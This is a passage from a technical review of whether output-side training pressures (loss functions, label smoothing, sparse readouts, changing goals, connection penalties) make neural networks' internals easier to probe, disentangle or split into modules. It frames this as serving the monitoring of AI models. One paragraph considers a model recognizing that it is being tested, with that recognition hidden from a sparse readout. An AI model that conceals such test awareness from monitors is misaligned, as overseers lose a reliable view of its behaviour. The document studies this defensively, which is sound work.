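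The networks' earlier layers were very similar regardless of the loss, with consistent differences only in the last third of the network, so a monitor that reads an earlier layer would avoid most of the effect. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all of the weights on each new task, the original loss also made little difference. That helps a developer who wants to reuse the network, but not a monitor, which has to read the network as it is.

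Collapse can also help when the monitored property matches the training classes. Kornblith and colleagues froze the networks' features and retrained a classifier for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 held-out images. Networks with greater class separation did better. Collapse can also help a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, which are easier to spot when familiar ones form tight clusters. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers tended to be better for detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) but worse for probes that had to recognize new classes (−0.60). The layers also differ in depth, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse.

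Harun and colleagues then built a network with both kinds of layer. One penalty keeps the representations in the main network spread out, and an added block near the output, with a fixed symmetric arrangement, encourages collapse. They reported good results on both tasks. The penalty that preserved detail acted directly on an inner layer, so this is partly an argument for shaping internal representations instead of relying on output pressure.

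### Are the zeros responsible?

Label smoothing can test whether sparse labels cause the tidy geometry, because it replaces a one-hot label with one that has no zeros. With ten classes and 5 percent smoothing, the correct class gets 0.955 and every other class gets 0.005. If the zeros produced the tidy geometry, smoothing should make it less tidy.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, found that smoothed labels produced tidier representations than one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class. They trained the same ResNet architectures with each kind of label on three image datasets for 800 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks trained with smoothed labels reached neural collapse faster and ended up with tighter classes and more symmetric class means. Label smoothing also raised class separation in Kornblith and colleagues'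 experiments, from 0.349 to 0.420.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to how each loss depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes. With a one-hot label, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a cat photo can score much higher for dog than for truck without raising the loss. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest only when all the wrong classes have equal probabilities, which pushes the network toward the symmetric arrangement. A denser label can therefore produce a tidier last layer while erasing the information that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

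*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compared ordinary label smoothing with a sparse version, which moves the expected loss on the wrong classes into the term for the correct one. In two-dimensional plots, the last hidden layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, looked almost identical under both losses. Such plots can hide differences, but these showed no sign that sparsity in the loss affected the representations.

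### Language models

A language model's training target is also one-hot, because only one token comes next in the training text. But the best prediction is often spread over several tokens. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. More than half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model therefore minimizes its average loss by giving the comma a probability of about 0.75 after that phrase.

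This rules out complete collapse. Suppose a comma follows two different contexts, and its correct probability is 0.75 in one and nearly 1 in the other. The model applies the same readout to both, so identical activations would give identical probabilities. It therefore has to represent the contexts differently even though the next token is the same.

Language modeling also fails to meet the other usual conditions for collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, developers rarely train to zero loss, and there are many more tokens than dimensions. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, which has a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. Their models had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for a perfectly symmetric arrangement. Even so, larger models and longer training brought the representations closer to collapse in some respects. The spread within each next-token class shrank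 relative to the distance between classes, and the class means became more evenly spaced.

The first of those trends may be partly an artifact. Wu and Papyan's measure of spread divides by an extra power of the distance between class means, so doubling every activation would cut the measure to a quarter without changing the geometry. Abrahao reports that a measure of this type produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

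Abrahao instead calculated shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale, in 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the variance in the next-to-last layer of 13 models, and 69 percent in GPT-2 XL, which has unusual geometry. Complete collapse would reduce this share to zero. The share showed no consistent trend with model size.

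Abrahao also proved a minimum for how much activations must vary when context determines the choice between two tokens. Suppose "he" should have a probability of 0.9 in half of the relevant contexts and 0.1 in the other half, with "she" taking the rest. The difference between the two tokens' scores must then be about +2.2 in some contexts and −2.2 in others. The readout is linear, so the activations have to differ as well. In general,

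variance of the score difference ≥ 16 × q(1 − q) × I

where q is the average probability of one of the tokens and I is the information that the context gives about the choice. In the example, q is 0.5 and I is about 0.37, so the minimum is about 1.5, while the actual variance is 4.8. All 286 token pairs that Abrahao measured satisfied the inequality, with a median variance 21 times the minimum.

Abrahao interprets the large variance within each next-token class as stored context. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, since the theorem concerns choices between tokens. In the trained models, the spread between tokens' average activations rose with the information needed to choose among them, but the total variance showed no such relationship. Probes would be needed to measure how much of the within-class variance holds details that a monitor could use.

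One-hot targets might still erase structure when every context is unique, as most long contexts are. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this in *Structure Before Collapse* with small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input contained an ID number, a shade such as dark red, and a specific kind of shape such as small circle. The label was one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs with the same color or shape had similar last-layer representations, even though the labels didn't link "red circle" to "red square". By 10,000 epochs, the larger models had moved close to an arrangement with all eight labels equally far apart.

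Under complete collapse, a probe that distinguishes dark red from light red would fail, because all red circles would have the same activations. A probe for red could still work if its training data covered all eight labels. But a probe trained only on circles and squares couldn't identify a red star, because each of its training examples would be equally far from red stars and blue stars. The early representations, which group inputs by color, should make that kind of generalization much easier.

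Zhao and colleagues found that this shared structure can remain visible in earlier layers after it fades near the readout, which is again a reason to monitor earlier layers. But their models trained on the same 800 examples thousands of times, while large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. In public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, Abrahao found that the share of variance between broad categories of token peaked early and then fell, but partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The steady loss of structure in the toy languages therefore doesn't describe ordinary language-model training. It may better describe fine-tuning for many epochs on a small labeled dataset.

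## When does making each output depend on few features separate those features?

Replacing two features with their sum and difference turns f = (2, 3) into (5, −1). The outputs stay the same if the readout changes to match, but the number of non-zero readout weights can rise or fall, depending on what the model has to output.

| What the task asks for | Weights on the original features | Features used | Weights on the sum and difference | Features used |
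|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| f₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| f₁ + f₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| f₁ − f₂ | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3f₁ + f₂ | (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |

A sparsity penalty on the readout favors whatever set of features the tasks are sparse in, whether or not people find those features natural. Suppose f₁ is the number of dogs in a photo and f₂ the number of cats, which most people would call the natural features. If a model only has to report how many pets there are and how far the dogs outnumber the cats, its readouts are sparsest when its features are f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, because each output then depends on only one feature.

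### Many tasks with one set of features

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that training on enough sparse tasks can force a network to separate its features completely. In their setup, all tasks share an encoder (the part of the network that turns an input into features), and each task has its own linear readout. They assume that some true set of features predicts the labels of every task linearly, and that a typical task needs only a few of them. Training uses inputs and labels, but not the true features or information about which of them a task needs.

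Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a bi-level optimization problem, in which one problem is nested inside another:

- Inner problem: for each task, hold the encoder fixed and find the best-fitting readout that uses no more features than the task's true readout.
- Outer problem: choose the encoder for which these readouts have the lowest average error.

The theorem assumes unlimited tasks and data, and that the tasks meet certain conditions. Under these assumptions, any encoder that solves the outer problem is disentangled, meaning that its features are the true ones up to order and scale.

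The two-feature example shows why limiting the number of features each readout uses matters. When the task is to output f₁, the true readout uses one feature. The mixed encoder turns the inputs (2, 3) and (4, 1) into (5, −1) and (5, 3). The correct outputs are 2 and 4, and no single weight on either mixed feature gives both. The mixed encoder therefore has a higher error than the original encoder, although their errors would be equal if the readout could use both features.

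### What has to be true of the tasks

Some of the theorem's conditions only ensure that the learned features are a linear mixture of the true ones. The label probabilities must determine the readout's scores, the inputs must vary in every feature, and there must be at least as many independent readout directions as features. Like the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues, which serves much the same purpose, these conditions leave the mixing matrix L undetermined.

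Two further conditions remove L. The first is that, for any two features, each must have some task that uses it without the other. If the tasks that depend on an object's color are the same ones that depend on its size, the penalty does not push the model to separate color from size. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that the model would then separate groups of features but leave the features within each group mixed.

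This condition becomes easy to meet as tasks accumulate, at least if tasks pick their features at random. If each of T tasks uses each of m features independently with probability p, the chance that some pair is never split in this way is at most

m(m − 1) × (1 − p(1 − p))^T

For six features, p = 0.5 and 50 tasks, that is about 1 in 59,000.

The other condition is that tasks using the same features must weight them in continuously varied ways. Lachapelle and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with a network that has three true features and only three tasks, which ask for f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₃. Suppose the network learns features a, b and c such that

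f₁ = 3a − b − c
f₂ = −a + b + 3c
f₃ = a + 3b + c

Each true feature is now a mix of all three learned features. But f₁ + f₂ = 2a + 2c, f₁ + f₃ = 4a + 2b, and f₂ + f₃ = 4b + 4c, so every task still uses exactly two features and the mixing doesn't increase the penalty. It would if there were a fourth task, 2f₁ + f₂, because that equals 5a − b + c, which uses three learned features instead of two. The theorem rules out cancellations like those in the first three tasks by assuming that the weights come from a distribution in which exact cancellation has probability zero.

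Unlike many earlier results on disentanglement, the theorem does not require the true features to be statistically independent. This is useful because real properties are often correlated.

### Why mixing costs weights

The proof first shows that each true feature is a weighted sum of learned features. The argument is much the same as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, with tasks in place of pairs of answers, because an encoder that solves the outer problem fits every task perfectly.

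The rest of the proof is a counting argument. A task that uses f₁ must use every learned feature in the formula for f₁, because the varied weights rule out cancellation. Since the mixing is invertible, we can pair each true feature with a different learned feature that appears in its formula. The learned readout therefore uses at least as many features as the true one on every task. It can't use more under the sparsity limit, so a task can use a learned feature only if it also uses the true feature paired with it.

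The partner of f₁ cannot also appear in the formula for f₂. If it did, some task that uses f₂ but not f₁ would have to use f₁'s partner too, which would exceed the limit. Each learned feature therefore appears in only one formula, so each true feature is a rescaled copy of one learned feature.

### Does it work in practice?

Training can't directly minimize a count, so Lachapelle and colleagues replaced the limit with an L1-type penalty on each task's readout. They trained the encoder using the derivative of the best sparse readout with respect to the encoder. The penalty requires fixing the scale of the features. In the example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an L1 norm of 1, because the mixed features are larger. If f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rescaling the mixed features to that variance changes their weights to (0.71, 0.71), with a norm of 1.41. Lachapelle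 and colleagues fixed the scale by normalizing the last layer. Without this step, the features grew without bound and the readouts were not very sparse.

They tested the method on 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated images that vary in six ways: floor color, wall color, object color, size, shape and orientation. For each task, they chose a random subset of these factors and used a randomly weighted sum of them, plus noise, as the label. Each task had 50 images. They never gave the network the factor values.

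They compared three methods. The first used the L1 penalty, which makes each readout a Lasso regression. The second used a squared penalty, which makes each readout a Ridge regression and doesn't favor zeros. The third applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the Ridge features, looking for a linear mixture whose components are statistically independent. To score the results, they matched each learned feature with a different true factor and averaged the absolute correlations between the pairs. This mean correlation coefficient is 1 when the match is perfect.

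With uncorrelated factors, Lasso scored 0.99, and a network trained without a penalty scored 0.63. At a correlation of 0.9, Lasso still scored 0.96, compared with 0.79 for Ridge. ICA did much worse as the correlations grew, as expected, since it assumes independence. The two-feature example suggests why Lasso still scores well when the factors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the L1 norm of the mixed readout falls from 1.41 to about 1.20, which is still more than 1.

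Except under very strong penalties, every method learned features that were close to a linear transformation of the true factors. With enough labeled examples, a linear probe could therefore recover floor color from any of these networks. The sparse readouts made individual features interpretable, but a monitor using linear probes could already get the same information without them.

Lachapelle and colleagues also deliberately broke the theorem's conditions. When the factors came in fixed pairs and each task used exactly one pair, Lasso still separated them reasonably well. When every task used all six factors, Lasso did poorly, scoring below Ridge. But it worked almost as well as before when every task used all six factors and most of the weights were small. Exact zeros in the true readouts may therefore matter less than a large gap in weight between the important features and the rest.

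A developer would find it hard to choose the penalty's strength. The reported scores use the best setting, and finding that setting requires knowing the true factors. Accuracy on held-out data doesn't help with the choice, because a mixed representation can predict just as well as a separated one.

miniImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs, has no true factors to compare the learned features with. Lachapelle and colleagues trained a network with about 16,000 features to distinguish five classes using five examples of each. Accuracy was unaffected at around 30 percent sparsity and fell at higher sparsity. Different tasks reused many of the same features. These results show that accurate classifiers don't need every feature, but not that the features correspond to separate concepts.

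### Too many features

The theorem assumes that the network has exactly as many features as there are true factors. If it has more, it can store a factor twice, and a task needs only one weight to use either copy. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six features for three factors. The network's disentanglement score, which reaches 100 when each learned feature corresponds to one factor, was 27.8 without a penalty and 71.9 with a sparsity penalty. With the sparsity penalty, the network found the right factors for each task but often split or duplicated them. Adding a penalty that encouraged tasks to share features raised the score to 98.8.

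Accuracy barely reflected these differences. On 3D Shapes, the two penalties together raised the score from 44.4 to 87.7, while accuracy went from 96.2 to 95.8 percent. Fumero and colleagues also found some benefit on real photographs. In a dataset where land birds usually appear on land, accuracy on land birds photographed over water rose from 52 to 73 percent, which suggests that the features mixed the bird with its background less. But they caution that their theorem's conditions probably fail on real data, which may not have a single true set of factors.

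Spare features create a worse problem when the network has at least as many features as outputs. The encoder can then compute each output and store it as a feature, so that every readout needs only one weight. In the pets example, a network with three features could store the number of dogs, the number of cats and their total. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 last-layer features could have one feature per class. Its last layer would be perfectly sparse and easy to describe, but it would only repeat the answers, and the computation that produced them would be one layer further back. The theorem rules this out by assuming far more tasks than features.

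### Making the readout sparse after training

Developers can also freeze a trained network and fit a new sparse readout to its features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this for image classifiers and for BERT, an early Google language model that they used to classify text. They fitted the readouts with the elastic net, which combines the L1 and squared penalties. The ordinary ImageNet classifier used 2,048 features for each class, and the sparse one used about 20 to 30.

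They then measured accuracy when the readout could use only its most heavily weighted features (ten for images, five for movie reviews), and when it could use only the remaining features.

| Readout | Accuracy with all features (%) | With the heaviest features only (%) | With the others only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
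| Movie reviews, dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Movie reviews, sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

Guessing gets about 50 percent of the movie reviews right, so the dense readout's five heaviest features were almost useless on their own. Someone who inspected only those five would have learned very little about how the classifier works. The sparse readout's five heaviest features accounted for all of its accuracy.

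Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what the classifiers would do. They showed online workers pictures representing five of the features used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. The workers then chose which of three photos the model would rate as the best match. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse readout and 36 percent with the dense one. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

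The sparse readouts also helped find mistakes. Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30 percent of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors. In 71 percent of cases, workers shown a misclassified image and a picture of the feature behind the wrong answer said the feature was present in the image, compared with 17 percent for a random feature.

Another test used a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat the names of religions and other groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse readout showed that the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse model classify them as non-toxic 74 percent of the time, and the original dense model 62 percent of the time. The sparse version had therefore exposed a flaw in the original.

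These are good results for a method that takes little compute, but they are little evidence of whether sparse readouts improve internal representations, because the features were frozen. Every activation stayed the same, so a probe on any layer would give the same result as before. Only the last step, from features to answer, became easier to understand. The explanations are also faithful only to the new model with the sparse readout, so any conclusion about the original model needs a separate check, like the one with toxic comments.

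In the two-feature example, a sparse readout fitted to frozen mixed features must either use two weights for f₁ or make errors. It can't turn (5, −1) back into (2, 3). Only training in which the penalty also changes the encoder can do that, and most of the evidence that such training separates features comes from artificial images with known factors.

### Would a large language model meet the conditions?

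Suppose a large language model has 10,000 last-layer features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The theorem fits this model most closely if each token's score is treated as a separate task, with its own row of readout weights.

The number of tasks looks sufficient. If each token depended on each feature independently with a probability of 0.001, or about ten features per token, roughly 23,000 tokens would give a 99 percent chance that every pair of features is split in the way the theorem requires. But real concepts don't occur independently. Any token that depends on whether the text is in formal French also depends on whether it is in French. The theorem also assumes unlimited, continuously varied tasks, which a fixed vocabulary can't supply, and it doesn't establish how close a finite number of tasks comes to the same result.

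Training on varied tasks can make features readable by a linear probe even without a sparsity penalty. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks and small transformers to answer many yes-or-no questions about noisy inputs. Each question asked which side of a random line a hidden point was on. They proved that if there are at least as many independent questions as coordinates, a network that answers optimally must represent the point's coordinates in a way that a linear probe can approximately read. With many more questions, the coordinates lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues call this disentangled, but single neurons in their recurrent networks still responded to mixtures of the coordinates. We would expect this from the pets example, because lines drawn at random are not sparse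 in any particular set of features.

Adding the same list of numbers to every token's readout weights leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can turn every zero weight into a non-zero one. The number of features a token uses therefore has no fixed meaning until the developer chooses a convention for that shared list.

Nobody knows the true number of features for each token either, which the theorem uses as its limit. Too weak a penalty leaves the features mixed, and too strong a penalty reduces the model's accuracy. One way to relax the requirement is to make the differences between readouts sparse, rather than the readouts themselves. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (2024) describes a method that arranges related settings in a tree and builds each setting's readout by adding changes along the branches. A readout can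 then use many features, as long as it differs from its neighbors in only a few.

A linear readout is a strong assumption because the right output can depend on how features interact. Suppose a review continues with "The film was" or "The film was not". Whether the next word should be "good" or "bad" depends on the reviewer's opinion and on the word "not", and each reverses the effect of the other. No weighted sum of the two can produce the right score, so the last layer needs a feature like "a positive word comes next". The readouts create no pressure for that layer to keep opinion and negation as separate features. Those two may exist only in earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

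*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2026) drops the linear assumption. It allows each task to depend on the underlying factors in any smooth way, and penalizes the number of factors that affect each task. The guarantee is weaker, because the method separates the factors that matter to a task from those that don't, but factors within the relevant group can remain mixed. Without the penalty, the model never treats too few factors as relevant, but it may mix in irrelevant ones. In experiments on images of cats, the features for "wearing a hat" also changed the image's colors unless the penalty was on. The theorem also requires the model to account for the whole input and not just the labels, so pressure on outputs alone isn't enough for the guarantee.

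*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) requires different classes to depend on different combinations of concepts, rather than requiring sparsity. Even fairly dense combinations can qualify. But according to the paper, in some cases no method of this kind can recover every concept.

Superposition is a more basic obstacle. The theorem needs at least one dimension for each feature that the outputs use, and a language model may have far more features than dimensions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied networks that predict class probabilities from underlying factors. They proved that with enough dimensions, the part of the representation that affects the outputs is linear in the factors. With too few, the best representation is generally not linear. Their experiments confirmed this on networks that needed eight dimensions. A nonlinear encoder predicted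 better than a linear one at two, four or six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight or ten. The proof by Lachapelle and colleagues therefore fails at its first step in a model with too few dimensions, before it uses sparsity.

Zhou and Klindt also found a way to get one factor per neuron without a sparse readout. If there are exactly as many neurons as factors, the factors are sparse and non-negative, and the network keeps its activations non-negative and small, each neuron must represent one factor. In simulations, all of their networks recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, but neurons matched individual factors only in networks with both sparse factors and non-negative activations. The added constraint is on the activations, so this result supports constraining a model's internals directly more than it supports training for sparse outputs.

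Researchers can also apply the sparse-task argument to a model that is already trained. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) reuses much of the proof by Lachapelle and colleagues, but it assumes that few concepts change between texts, not that each output needs few features. It recovers those changes up to order and scale. The method doesn't require retraining the language model, but it is direct interpretability work because it starts from the model's activations.

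### Concepts that no output needs

These results cover only factors that affect the outputs or that the training data otherwise reveal. If a model's readout ignores some direction in its last layer, the activations can vary along that direction in any way without changing the loss. Zhou and Klindt's theorem includes an explicit term for this variation, which can be any nonlinear function of the underlying factors. Making the readout sparse doesn't help, because its weights on that direction are already zero.

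Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ran into the same limit with reward models, which developers train on human ratings and then use to train language models. They treat each rater as a task and assume that each rater's judgments depend on a few properties of the response. If one rater responds to properties 1 through 4 and another to properties 3 through 5, their method aims to isolate properties 3 and 4, which influence both raters. It recovers these as a group rather than individually, so it doesn't need, for every pair of properties, a rater who responds to one but not the other.

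Ng and colleagues note that a property that raters ignore can't in general be recovered. The method also can't distinguish quality from a bad property that influences every rater, such as length when all raters prefer longer responses. Their proof covers this setting, but their experiments test one in which the developer already has a measure of the unwanted property.

This limits what sparse readouts can do for monitoring. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. Even if that recognition changes which words the model writes, the model may have converted it into ordinary preferences between words by the last layer, and the readout needs only those preferences. A sparse readout could then separate the features for the words without producing a feature for "this is a test". To get that feature from output pressure, the developer would have to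 add a task directly about testing. That requires labeled examples, which the developer could also use to train a probe.

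## Does training on changing tasks or penalizing connections split a network into modules?

A network that divides into parts with their own jobs should be easier to study than one in which every unit affects everything else. Researchers could examine one part at a time, and a monitor could watch only the relevant part. Researchers call these parts modules, but they use the word in two senses. In structural modularity, the units in a module have many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. In functional modularity, they are jointly responsible for one function and have little effect on other functions. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other.

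### Measuring modules

The usual measure of structural modularity is a score called Q. It compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share we would expect if the same units had random connections. For a given way of dividing the network,

Q = sum over modules of [connections inside the module / all connections − (connection ends in the module / all connection ends)²]

Researchers search for the division with the highest Q and report that value. In a weighted network, they usually sum the absolute weights of the connections instead of counting the connections.

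The two-neuron network that reports whether a sentence is in French and whether it mentions a dog has six units: two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. When each fact has its own neuron, the network has four connections in two separate chains. Each chain has two of the connections and four of the eight connection ends, so Q = 2 × (2/4 − (4/8)²) = 0.5. After the 45-degree turn, each neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs, making eight connections. The same division now gives Q = 2 × (2/8 − (8/16)²) = 0, and no other division gives a higher Q.

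Q can't exceed 0.5 for a network divided into two modules, while ten equal and unconnected modules would score 0.9, so scores from different kinds of network are hard to compare. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that the standard algorithm for finding the best division of a layered network tended to cut a single module into pieces from different layers. They got better divisions by also measuring how isolated each module was and whether its units were active together.

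Two common tests for functional modularity are familiar from brain research. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) explains that neuroscientists either look for areas that are active together or study which abilities an injury takes away. The injury test works well on the two-neuron network. If we silence the first neuron in the original version, the network stops reporting French but still reports dogs perfectly. In the turned version, a plain French sentence produces 0.5 for French and 0.5 for dog when the first neuron is silenced.

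### Changing the goal

The best-known evidence that the required outputs alone can produce modules comes from Kashtan and Alon (2005). They evolved small networks instead of training them by gradient descent. In each generation, the best-performing networks left the most copies, with random mutations. One of their tasks uses a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network has to answer a question about them, such as whether both sides contain an object or whether at least one side does.

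These two questions share the same subproblems, finding an object on the left and finding one on the right, and differ only in the last step. When Kashtan and Alon kept the goal fixed, evolution produced non-modular networks. When they kept switching between goals that shared subproblems, known as modularly varying goals, it produced modular networks, which also adapted faster to new goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later presented a simplified, exactly solvable model of this process, in which modules also emerge quickly.

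Changing the task during training seems to get around the problem that outputs don't determine internals. At any moment, a modular and a non-modular network with the same outputs get the same score. But when the question changes from "both" to "either", a network with one unit for the left object and one for the right needs to change only its last step, while a network that mixes the two sides may need changes throughout. Over many switches, the score therefore favors networks that are easy to change, even though it doesn't measure connections.

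Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, measured how large this advantage can be by taking networks that answered one retina question perfectly and switching them to the other. Networks evolved under a penalty on connections, which were mostly modular, needed a median of 3 generations to go from "both" to "either". Networks evolved without the penalty needed 65. In the other direction, the medians were 12 generations with the penalty and 222.5 without it.

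Changing goals don't reliably produce modules, though. Clune and colleagues found the effect in their retina experiments, but it weakened when the goals changed too slowly. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated over time. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes had to match the alternating targets. An earlier model that did evolve modules differed in several ways, such as using simultaneous rather than alternating targets.

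Whether a network becomes modular may also depend on how mutations change its connections. In the model studied in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals in which particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs lead to modular networks when mutations multiply connection strengths by random numbers, but not when they add random numbers. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak. For example, multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51, a strong connection. Ordinary gradient training also adds a correction to each weight at every step, although the corrections aren't random.

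*Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post about modularity, points out that the papers proposing the idea never formally defined a modular change in the environment, so it is unclear which changes should count. The team behind the post also tried to reproduce the retina result and tentatively concluded that it doesn't replicate.

Even if the effect were reliable, it wouldn't come from training for sparse outputs. Each retina network gives a single true-or-false answer, and nothing pushes that answer toward zero. The effect depends on changing the questions while keeping their subproblems the same. To apply this to a language model, a developer would need to know which subproblems the model should separate and then design a series of tasks that recombines them. Training on a fixed mixture of many tasks isn't equivalent, because the model never has to adapt from one goal to another.

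### Making connections costly

Clune and colleagues showed that modules can evolve without any change in the goal. They kept the question fixed at "is there an object on both sides?" and compared two groups of 50 runs, with 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations per run. In one group, the algorithm selected networks only for correct answers on the 256 possible patterns. In the other, it also penalized the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but applied this penalty only a quarter of the time so that correct answers mattered more.

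| Result after 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules (% of runs) | 0 | 56 |
| Separate units that solve the left and right subproblems perfectly (% of runs) | 0 | 39 |
| Median share of correct answers (%) | 98 | 100 |

To understand the result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found perfect networks across the whole range, which explains why selecting for correct answers didn't favor modules. Among the perfect networks with lower penalties, however, a lower penalty went with higher modularity. Likewise, the modular version of the two-neuron network has four connections, while the turned version has eight.

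They also ruled out several other explanations. Connection length wasn't essential, because networks still became more modular when the cost was just the number of connections. Using a random number as the second objective didn't increase modularity. Neither did making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them, which didn't reduce the number of connections either. A connection cost produced higher modularity with changing goals than in a fixed environment.

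One of their control tasks shows that a high Q doesn't by itself mean a network has found real subproblems. The network had to answer whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina and doesn't divide naturally into left and right halves. Penalizing connections still increased Q, though to a lower level than on the divisible task.

Penalizing connections can also make a network hierarchical, with modules made up of smaller modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that networks evolved with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical, while those evolved without one did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

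### Giving neurons a location

A developer can use the same idea in gradient training by adding an L1 penalty on the weights. But a standard layer has no layout. We can reorder its neurons, along with their connections, without changing the outputs or the L1 penalty. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and charges more for long connections. The objective is

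total loss = prediction error + λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight)

with a similar penalty on each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its input. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 2 contributes 1 to the sum, and the same weight over a distance of 0.2 contributes only 0.1. Training can lower the cost by shrinking long connections or by using nearby neurons for the same job.

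Gradient descent can get stuck here, because moving a computation from one neuron to another may require many changes that are harmful until all are complete. Liu and colleagues therefore added a swapping procedure. About every 200 training steps, the algorithm picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and tries swapping each one's position with that of every other neuron in its layer. It then makes the swap that reduces the wiring penalty most. Each neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so swapping doesn't change the function the network computes.

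In one test, a network with four inputs was trained to produce two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two unconnected parts, one for each output. In another test, the output was the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer ended up with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the expression under the square root. Both networks are unusually easy to read, but the formulas are also very simple. On a comparison task, a plain L1 penalty made the network fairly sparse but not modular, and using distances and swaps together worked best.

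### Which penalties produce modules?

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied the effect of noise rather than a penalty on wiring. They trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input, so the ideal solution is four separate channels. Networks trained without noise learned the task but didn't separate the channels, and neither did networks with noise of a constant size. When the noise in each neuron grew with its activity, as it does in real neurons, the networks split into four modules.

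Part of the difference comes from how noise passes through a connection. If a neuron has noise of variance σ², a connection of weight w adds an expected squared error of σ²w² to the next neuron. Constant noise therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which stays the same when we rotate the features. If the variance also grows with the neuron's activation h, the error becomes σ²w²|h| or σ²w²h², depending on how fast the noise grows. Qian and colleagues call the sum of these terms, without σ², the weighted-activity penalty. Adding this penalty to the loss produced modules even without noise.

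In the two-neuron network, when each fact has its own neuron, the |h| version of the penalty on the readout is 1 for a plain French sentence and 2 for a French sentence about a dog. After the turn, it is 1.41 for both. The modular version therefore has a lower average penalty only if the facts don't occur together too often. If they are independent and equally common, each must be true of less than about 59 percent of sentences. With h² in place of |h|, the two versions always have the same penalty. This fits one of Qian and colleagues' controls, in which noise of that kind produced no modules in a purely linear network, although their networks with nonlinear neurons did become modular under it.

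With the weighted-activity penalty, the networks also mixed channels only where the task required it. They mixed two inputs in the first layer and kept four separate channels afterward when the task required mixing before processing, and they kept the channels separate until the last layer when it required mixing at the end. But the amount of data the networks needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of independent channels. If ten examples were enough to map out one channel, four channels would need on the order of 10,000 or more. This is a serious obstacle for a language model, which may have thousands of features, unless most of its subproblems involve only a few features at a time.

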